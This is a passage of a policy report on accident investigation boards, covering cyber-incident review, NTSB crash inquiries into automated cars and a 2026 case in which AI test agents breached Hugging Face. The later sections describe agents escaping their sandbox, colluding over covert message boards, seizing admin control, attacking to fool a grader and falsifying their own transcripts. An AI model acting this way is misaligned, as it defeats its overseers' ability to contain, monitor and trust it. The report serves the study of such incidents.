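Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company and had helped write the Harvard report, was the harshest critic. She said that if the NTSB worked like the board, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive would investigate crashes. She thought the board's advice so far amounted to installing updates and using better login checks, which everyone already knew to do, and that companies needed a step-by-step account of how an organisation came to neglect such things. She wanted an independent agency with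 full-time investigators and subpoena power. She would not give the existing board that power, because its industry members could use it against competitors.

Trey Herr, whose program at the Atlantic Council produced the DFRLab study, replied that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the technology to be useful. He preferred a core of full-time members, with substitutes for any part-time members who had to withdraw. This would keep the expertise and leave enough independent votes to challenge a powerful company.

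John Miller spoke for a trade association of 80 large technology companies. The companies disagreed about whether industry should have seats on the board, but agreed that the board should publish its criteria for choosing cases and protect what companies told it. Miller opposed subpoenas for the time being. CISA was still writing rules that would require companies to report incidents, and he thought the government should first see how much information those rules produced. He also worried that subpoenas would make companies less willing to work with CISA.

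Herr answered that an incident report was like the label on a folder, and the board's job was to supply the contents. His argument is the stronger one, because a company can report a stolen key on time without explaining why its staff failed to protect it. But Miller's worry about trust proved justified even without subpoenas.

Homeland Security had already proposed a compromise in a draft law that would have let the board subpoena companies that refused to cooperate. Regulators and people suing a company could not have used information the company provided voluntarily, but they could have used anything the board had to subpoena, giving companies a strong reason to cooperate early. Congress never gave the board these powers.

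Senator Richard Blumenthal said that even the NTSB's advice often goes unused, and asked how a cyber board would do better. Better powers would not solve this problem. Herr suggested requiring two or three key agencies to respond to the board's advice, but admitted that the board had a harder task than the NTSB. After an air crash, the FAA is the obvious body to act, whereas advice about software may be meant for thousands of companies that no single regulator oversees.

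### Investigating while the attacker is still there

Unlike an air crash, a computer intrusion may still be under way when investigators arrive. The Log4j review was closer to emergency advice than to an investigation of a finished event. In November 2022, four months after the report, CISA disclosed that hackers working for the Iranian government had used the flaw to get into a federal agency.

Attackers can also read the reports. The organisers of the Harvard workshop accepted this risk and recommended publishing as much as possible, with some sections restricted. At the hearing, Wheeler argued that secrecy mostly hurts small businesses, because foreign intelligence services probably know the sensitive details by the time a report comes out. This argument is more convincing for an old flaw than for one that many companies have yet to fix.

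Unlike the NTSB, a cyber board can't hand over the lead whenever an event turns out to be a crime, because most of its important cases are crimes or espionage. DFRLab suggests that the board leave the attackers to the police and study the conditions that let them in. Much of the board's work on Microsoft took this approach, but its report on Lapsus$ was about a group of criminals.

The most serious difficulty appeared in the fourth review, of the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon, who had broken into American telephone and internet companies. CISA, which ran the board's staff and had a seat on it, was helping the victims in late 2024, and some companies feared that it would pass what it learned to the board. Greene, then a senior official at CISA, spent weeks assuring companies that it would not. He was astonished that they were more comfortable talking to agencies that pursue criminals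 or gather intelligence than to CISA, whose only job was defense.

The board thus made companies more guarded during an emergency, even though it had no power to compel anyone. Greene now calls its closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in the design. He would move its staff elsewhere, write into its charter that it has no special access to other agencies' work, and wait until responders have contained an intrusion before starting a review. But some intrusions last for years, and waiting would delay lessons that could help other victims.

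### Dismissal by memo

In January 2025, immediately after President Trump's inauguration, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of several of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In his memo, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board had not finished its Salt Typhoon review.

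Unlike the Chemical Safety Board, the cyber board existed only by presidential order, so its members had no terms fixed by statute, and one official could dismiss them all at once. A year earlier, Congress had debated making the board permanent but had not done so.

Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that the administration kept Biden's order in force while repealing others on cybersecurity, and that senators including Mark Warner urged the department to re-establish the board. In September 2025, Greene wrote that the administration had still not appointed anyone to the board. In November 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on a proposal for a new body, which suggests that the old one was still inactive almost two years after the dismissals.

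## Automated-driving crashes investigated by a transport board

The NTSB, the model for the Cyber Safety Review Board, has investigated crashes of partly automated cars since 2016. These cars increasingly use machine learning, software that learns to recognise trucks or pedestrians from large numbers of examples. Even the software's makers may be unable to explain a particular mistake. NTSB investigators could show how a company's decisions had made a crash more likely, but had more trouble explaining why the software had misidentified what was on the road.

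### Three verdicts on a Florida crash

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla drove under a truck crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Seven weeks later the NTSB's chairman, Christopher Hart, told an audience in Washington that there would certainly be fatal crashes involving self-driving cars. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he did not yet know about Brown's death, which Tesla announced that same day. Unlike an airline, a carmaker has no duty to notify the board of an accident.

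The police, the vehicle regulator and the board reached different conclusions. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver for having his truck across the road. The vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concluded that Brown was also at fault, because he could have reacted if he had been looking. The board agreed that he was inattentive, but also cited his overreliance on the automation. Its investigators found that in 37 and a half minutes on Autopilot, Brown had touched the wheel only eight times, in response to warnings, and had once gone six minutes without touching it. The board asked six manufacturers to find better ways of detecting whether a driver is paying attention.

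The three bodies had different jobs. Police look for traffic offences and NHTSA looks for defects that would justify a recall, so neither had much reason to ask why an ordinary driver would stop watching the road.

The board needed Tesla's help to read the car's data, and a Tesla engineer who had once been a crash investigator joined its team. Even so, a board staff member said in September 2017 that the data showed the car had not detected the truck, but "it was not sufficient to let us know why".

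### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo struck and killed her. The car was driving itself in a test by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB heard about the crash the next day and sent a team. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that studied the car's automation: a board investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's testing group and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied data from the whole trip and, at the board's request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The investigators used these to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg, and the board published the reconstruction in *Collision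 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
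| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

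The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently, so they had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, although she got no alert. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. By then impact was 0.2 seconds away and braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently. It was traveling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

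The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and concluded that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and it assumed in its model that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

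### What Uber's data could not settle

The investigators checked some of Uber's evidence against other records. Data from Volvo's recorders matched Uber's on the car's speed and movement. The operator said her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's control tablet. The tablet's log showed no such use, and records the police obtained from the streaming company showed the program playing throughout the trip.

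Volvo's recorders contained nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so that part of the reconstruction depends on data from the company under investigation. Nothing suggests that Uber withheld or altered any data. But the automation group included no independent specialist in machine learning, the kind of outside expert that RAND had urged the board to use almost twenty years earlier.

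The report also doesn't fully explain why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but another says the software could classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks and might predict that they would cross if the classification held steady. In its analysis, the board mostly says that identifying objects is hard for any such system. As in Florida, the investigators knew the car had failed to recognise something, but not exactly why.

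The investigators could still explain a great deal, because people had written the rules through which an unstable classification led to a fatal crash. Uber's engineers had chosen to discard the tracking history, delay the braking and turn off Volvo's system. Uber could change these choices without knowing why the classification kept switching, and it had changed all three by the time the board reported. In Uber's simulation, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. A car with fewer hand-written rules would give investigators fewer such choices to examine.

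### From the operator to the regulators

The board had enough evidence to blame the operator and stop there. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators also asked why Uber had relied so heavily on one person. Until autumn 2017, the company put two people in each test car. It then removed the second, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Uber's testing group had no safety department, and its head of operations was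 also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

Uber's managers also had good reason to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Government oversight was weak too. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted them, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. Arizona did not require an application to test a car with someone in it.

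The members adopted the report on 19 November 2019, 20 months after the crash. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the underlying evidence was public about two weeks earlier. In the probable cause statement, the members put the operator's distraction first and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. They did not mention NHTSA there, though they criticised it at length elsewhere in the report.

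This order is hard to reconcile with the board's own analysis that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If they are, Uber's decision to depend on a single human monitor seems at least as important as her failure to monitor. In the Potomac case, the members ranked the FAA's decisions ahead of the pilots' mistakes.

### What later investigators reused

The Tempe report is a good test of whether a permanent board accumulates expertise. To explain the operator's behavior, the investigators drew on the Florida crash and on one in Culver City, California, where a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck in January 2018. In all three cases, a person had stopped watching a system that usually worked. The investigators called this automation complacency, and cited as evidence the board's report on a cruise ship that ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. They also judged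 Uber's management by a framework the FAA promotes in aviation.

This is institutional memory, and a commission on self-driving cars might not have thought to look at a ship. But the board mostly reused knowledge about people and organisations. Its earlier reports were much less help in understanding the software, because the Florida investigators had not learned why that car failed to detect the truck.

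In March 2026 the board members considered together two fatal crashes involving Ford cars with hands-free driver assistance. In the first, in February 2024, the car hit a stationary Honda on a Texas interstate, according to the NTSB's opening statement. Studying the crashes together lets investigators look for a common cause. But partly automated cars hitting stopped vehicles had been a familiar problem since Culver City, and the board's earlier report had not prevented another such crash.

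### Tesla's cooperation and the missing rules

In March 2018, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash in Mountain View, California. Tesla published its own account of the crash during the investigation. The board then removed the company as a party to the investigation, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The board could still demand evidence, but removing a party can hinder an investigation because investigators lose the help of the engineers who understand the data best.

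Most of the six manufacturers that received the Florida recommendation on driver attention replied with plans. Tesla had still not replied when the board met to decide the cause of the Mountain View crash in February 2020.

After the Tempe crash, the board asked NHTSA to make safety assessments compulsory for companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. It sent these recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). NHTSA met the deadline, replying on 6 March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020), but a prompt reply doesn't show that a recommendation was adopted. Companies must now report certain crashes to NHTSA, yet in 2026 Aleksandar Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, still described an industry that certifies its own safety.

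The crash itself had quicker effects. Uber stopped testing the next day, and when it resumed nine months later, it again put two people in each car. Pennsylvania officials told the board that the crash had strongly influenced their testing guidance of July 2018, more than a year before the final report. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its rules for other companies by the time the board reported.

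### The Tesla in the living room

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at high speed, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had been using the self-driving software. Within days, Tesla's head of AI said the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

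The NTSB announced an investigation on 24 June (Transport Topics, 2026) and released preliminary information three weeks later. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) says that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which he was supposed to supervise, but that data from the car showed a manual override with the accelerator. Fortune (2026) took this finding to suggest that the software was not to blame.

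An independent investigator is useful to Tesla because many people would not have believed the company's account on its own. But the finding doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. If he mistook it for the brake, for example, investigators would need to ask whether drivers make that mistake more often when a car has been doing the driving. They can use the Tempe report as a model for such questions.

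NHTSA has a much larger caseload. It has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. It is also examining 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, and whether Tesla reported crashes late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Late reports make it harder for any investigator to find a pattern, because some of the crashes are missing.

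### Learning across robotaxi companies

Bauranov wants the whole robotaxi industry to learn from each failure, as airlines do. He starts with a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, when another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car pulled over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, and the scandal eventually led General Motors to close the company. Eight months later a robotaxi from Waymo, a competitor, hit a metal barrier, kept moving with it attached and scraped five parked vehicles.

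Bauranov proposes that companies describe incidents in the same terms and report near misses such as emergency braking and remote takeovers. When one company's car shows a dangerous behavior, NHTSA could order every company to test for that behavior and prove by a deadline that the problem is fixed. The FAA already issues similar orders for aircraft. Independent analysts would publish their findings on some of the serious incidents. Bauranov thinks this would be easier than in aviation, because there are few companies, the cars record detailed evidence and software fixes spread quickly.

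The proposal to regulate behavior is sensible because investigators may never learn why two companies' software made the same mistake. But by Bauranov's count, Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides. Waymo failed to learn from its own cars' mistakes when they illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. NHTSA can already order a recall in such a case, although it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

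Bauranov also cites the FAA's program for sharing safety data as a model of collaboration, though the NTSB could not freely search that data before the Potomac collision. A robotaxi version would need to let independent investigators look for patterns before anyone dies. Companies would probably resist, because their competitors and people suing them would want the same data.

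## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and its privately arranged investigation

When a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas in June 2026, the NTSB announced an investigation within days. The next month, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, and no public board had the job of finding out why. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have taken the case, but it apparently still had no members. OpenAI instead invited outside researchers to investigate, but limited what they could examine. They reported within a month and gave a better explanation than OpenAI did of why the systems attacked. But the limits kept them from examining how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, where an accident board would probably have looked for organisational causes.

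### A break-in during a test

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can attack computer systems. It runs many copies of the model as agents, programs that work through a task on their own, sometimes for days. In July 2026 it started tens of thousands of agents on one such test, ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

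OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, according to a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

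Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. The following day OpenAI told Hugging Face that it had found stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. By then, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had realised that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

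### Warnings since May

The agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used a weakness in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

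On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call traced the activity to the message board and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents crashed the service by overloading it. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board running the next day.

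The company admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance in early July. It deserves credit for publishing this, but its account leaves out the decisions an accident investigator would most want to understand. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* asks who authorised the restart, and whether anyone passed on what the internal team had seen in May. The people who noticed the message board may not have had the authority to stop the tests, or may have thought that agents cheating on a test was normal, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

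### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI's lawyers worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, on the technical investigation. Companies often hire security experts through lawyers, partly because this can keep the experts' findings confidential in a lawsuit. To study the agents' behavior, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

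METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to terms on 29 July under which two METR employees and one from Redwood would spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

| | What the investigators had | What was missing or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the records from 7 July onward | The first message boards in May; the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network |
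| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board; about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Power to compel testimony |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved | The unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent |
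| Questions | What the agents did, why, how they cooperated and whether they hid it | The safeguards, the causes in training and OpenAI's response |

METR had recently published a list of questions for such an investigation, and six of the seven questions that OpenAI agreed to were close to ones on that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was fair, and the design had contributed, but the question directed attention to the test, while the agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how their behavior arose in training.

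OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. METR says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this. After the Potomac collision, by contrast, the NTSB published more than 19,000 pages of evidence.

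### What the outsiders found

OpenAI's 37-page report and METR's 91-page report came out on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents divided up the work, and a few gave assignments to hundreds of others. At the attack's height, more than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

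The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI described the break-in as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

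The agents' motive affects what a company should do next. OpenAI would have achieved little here by keeping the solutions out of reach, because the agents were mostly not after them. METR points instead to the target programs in the test, 30 to 40 per cent of which the test's designers estimate are impossible to break into in the required way. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for ways to cheat, and the shared service gave it other agents to cheat with. The conclusion about motive is a judgment about the main reason, since Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents did hope to find particular solutions.

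### Evidence that the agents could alter

The investigators also had to deal with agents that tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the scorer would read them. Crash investigators rarely face this problem, because flight recorders do not falsify their own data. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry. The false entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better forgeries.

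Many of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying to protect other agents, but was not confident it would have noticed.

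A permanent board would face the same difficulty, though it could choose a model from a different company. It would also need a lot of money. METR estimates that its six days of work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is nearly 3 per cent of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget.

### How much a company's consent can buy

For a one-off commission, the investigation was very quick. The report came out four weeks after the agreement, while the NTSB needed almost six weeks to issue its first urgent recommendations on the Potomac collision. The investigators already understood the technology, so they did not have to spend months learning it. OpenAI also gave them more than it had first promised, supplying a much larger set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the records. METR says this greatly strengthened the report.

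Cooperation on this scale might have been harder to get with a subpoena. Transocean, for example, resisted one for a long time after the Macondo blowout. METR's conclusion about motive also suggests that OpenAI didn't simply get the report it wanted. Even so, the arrangement reversed the roles in the American party system of accident investigation, because the company decided what to examine and the outsiders supplied the expertise.

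METR acknowledges the pressure this created. It took no payment from OpenAI beyond the computing credits, but its work depends on good relations with AI companies. While drafting the report, its staff knew that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because a manufacturer such as Boeing can't decline to have a crash investigated.

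The limits on scope soon looked more serious. Within two weeks, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI agents that had used it to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI that, according to these researchers, the company had known about the site by June. The METR team had noticed that agents sometimes communicated outside the main message board, and its belief that this was a small share of the traffic related to the attack may well be right. But the team was not allowed to investigate whether the attack was part of a larger pattern, and the German website suggests that it was.

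In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, dismissed the investigation as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". He is right about how they were chosen but undervalues what they found. If METR had turned down the terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, including its less convincing explanation of the motive. The Columbia board also began with a charter written by the agency it was investigating, but its members objected and got a better one. The METR team's objections got it more evidence but didn't change the questions it was investigating.

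No outside body has the job of checking what OpenAI does next. The company published its own plan for better containment, monitoring, training and incident response, and METR had agreed not to assess that plan.

### Letters, probes and a lawsuit

Politicians and campaigners began asking for a public investigation as the private one was starting. The table shows what the main responses called for. It is based on the letters, including Ogles (2026), and on reporting by MeriTalk, Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and ABC News (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

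| Date in 2026 | Who | What they asked for | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | A coalition of AI policy and safety groups, writing to the White House | An independent investigation of the causes, the safeguards and the reporting of incidents | Learning |
| 31 July | Andy Ogles, chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | Information on the limits of safeguards and the security of test environments | Learning |
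| 10 August | House Democrats led by Greg Casar | The agents' logs, and an investigation of possible negligence | Accountability |
| 9 September | Josh Hawley, Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Answers to 16 questions, and internal documents | Accountability |
| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal | A list of all escapes by agents, and the limits OpenAI had put on METR | Both |
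| 10 September | Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies, so that they could assess the models | Prevention |
| November | California | A civil judgment against OpenAI for unsafe testing and misleading the public | Accountability |

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but that probe reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

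The coalition came closest to asking for a safety investigation. It wanted the administration to work with independent auditors, find out how the breach had happened and identify steps to prevent another. Ogles pointed out that safeguards against misuse can also stop defenders from using AI models to analyse an attack. Future investigators will have to deal with this problem, which METR's team also had until OpenAI gave it a version of its model without those restrictions.

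Most of the later demands were about fault. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, and objected that the company had redacted important details. Rep. Casar's office had already asked Congress to investigate OpenAI's "culpability". By September, according to The Next Web, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader probe. It is legitimate for elected politicians to ask about fault. But an employee who helped decide on the July restart now has little reason to explain it frankly, because none of the people asking could offer the protection that aviation investigators give a pilot.

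Hawley's letter, which asked 16 questions and set a deadline, was also only a request, not a subpoena. OpenAI had answered Casar's first letter by pointing mainly to reports and presentations that were already public. Casar complained that the company still had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether, as press reports claimed, staff had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests. An OpenAI spokesman said in an emailed statement, quoted by the Associated Press, that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

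California seems to have learned more. According to SGGP, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 public. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and the two sides may count incidents differently. If the figures are right, state investigators learned of dozens of cases that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed. The search for fault also brought out new facts at Erebus. But California has no duty to turn these cases into advice for other companies.

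European law has stronger reporting requirements for companies than American law. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, an EU regulator. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

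### The same kind of breach at other companies

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced three incidents. MeriTalk reports that Claude had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by another company, and had then broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing its old tests after it heard about the Hugging Face breach. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests involving Irregular, a contractor that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said the incidents involving Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

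They may have been separate events with a common cause. In each case, a company asked a model to practise attacking computers in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and the model got out. A contractor's mistake can affect several clients, but each client sees only its own tests. An investigator with every client's records could notice that the same contractor or the same kind of fault kept appearing, much as the NTSB looked at two Ford crashes together.

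The main difficulty with this argument is that Anthropic didn't know about its own three cases until it searched for them, so an investigator who waited for companies to report would have heard nothing about them. To find the pattern before July, the investigator would have needed the power to search the companies' test records, or to order every company to search its own after the first serious case. Such an order could produce results quickly, since Anthropic's review took at most nine days, the time between OpenAI's announcement and its own. OpenAI's internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report that, and the other companies had then been ordered to search their records, the investigator might have brought all these cases together in time.

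The general pattern also appears to have been known before the breach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The July tests went ahead even though an outside organisation had already looked across the industry. OpenAI also had a series of warnings from its own agents and did not see how they fitted together. This suggests that the companies lacked both someone to spot the problem and someone with the authority to make them stop and fix it. Recognising a remedy was not enough in aviation either, as the NTSB had seen the value of ADS-B In seventeen years before the Potomac collision.

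Better records could settle part of the question. The most useful would be a list of every escape at each company, including the 80 or more that California describes, with the dates when each happened and when staff first noticed it. If most came after June, or nobody noticed them at the time, a shared investigator would have had few known escapes to study. The contractor's records could show whether the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google had the same technical fault or only looked alike.

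Even a complete list would be read with hindsight, because readers now know which warnings mattered. A fairer test would give experienced investigators only the records from before 7 July, mixed with the many harmless failures that any testing program produces. They would have to identify the danger and write a recommendation specific enough to have prevented the breach. Running this test would require someone to collect files from several competing companies, and by September OpenAI had not released even the logs that Casar had requested.

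## Proposed boards for AI incidents and how they would work

Two bills in Congress would have a public board investigate incidents like the Hugging Face breach, so investigators would no longer need an invitation from the company involved. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The bills differ most on how independent the board would be and whether it could compel a company to hand over evidence.

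### The two bills compared

The details of Markey's bill below come from Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) and ExecutiveGov. The details of the ROOT CAUSE Act come from ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* and Infosecurity Magazine.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the board | Independent, but coordinating with the secretary of commerce | Inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
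| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party | Set by governance rules that also cover conflicts of interest |
| Subjects | Major cyber incidents, near misses, weaknesses shared across a sector, gaps in regulation | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
| Decision to investigate | No voting rule reported | Majority vote, using published criteria |
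| Evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; no subpoena power reported |
| Enforcement | None | None |
| Results | Public reports with findings and recommendations | Root causes and recommendations, with regular oversight by Congress |

Markey's board would look much like the NTSB. Its members would also be as vulnerable to removal by the president, since fixed terms did not stop the White House from removing the NTSB's vice chairman in 2025. The board's link to the commerce secretary could later become a problem, because another bill would have the Commerce Department decide which AI models are dangerous enough to need reporting. The board might then have to criticise the department's choices.

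The ROOT CAUSE Act would create its board by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statutory basis when one official dismissed all its members by memo. But the new board would also be part of CISA, and Greene, who served on the old board, considers that board's closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design.

Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act also differ on how far it would protect companies and their staff. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability, while ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. The second protection is much stronger, because a court could not rely on the report. An engineer deciding how frankly to talk to the board would want to know which one applied. NTSB investigations have both protections.

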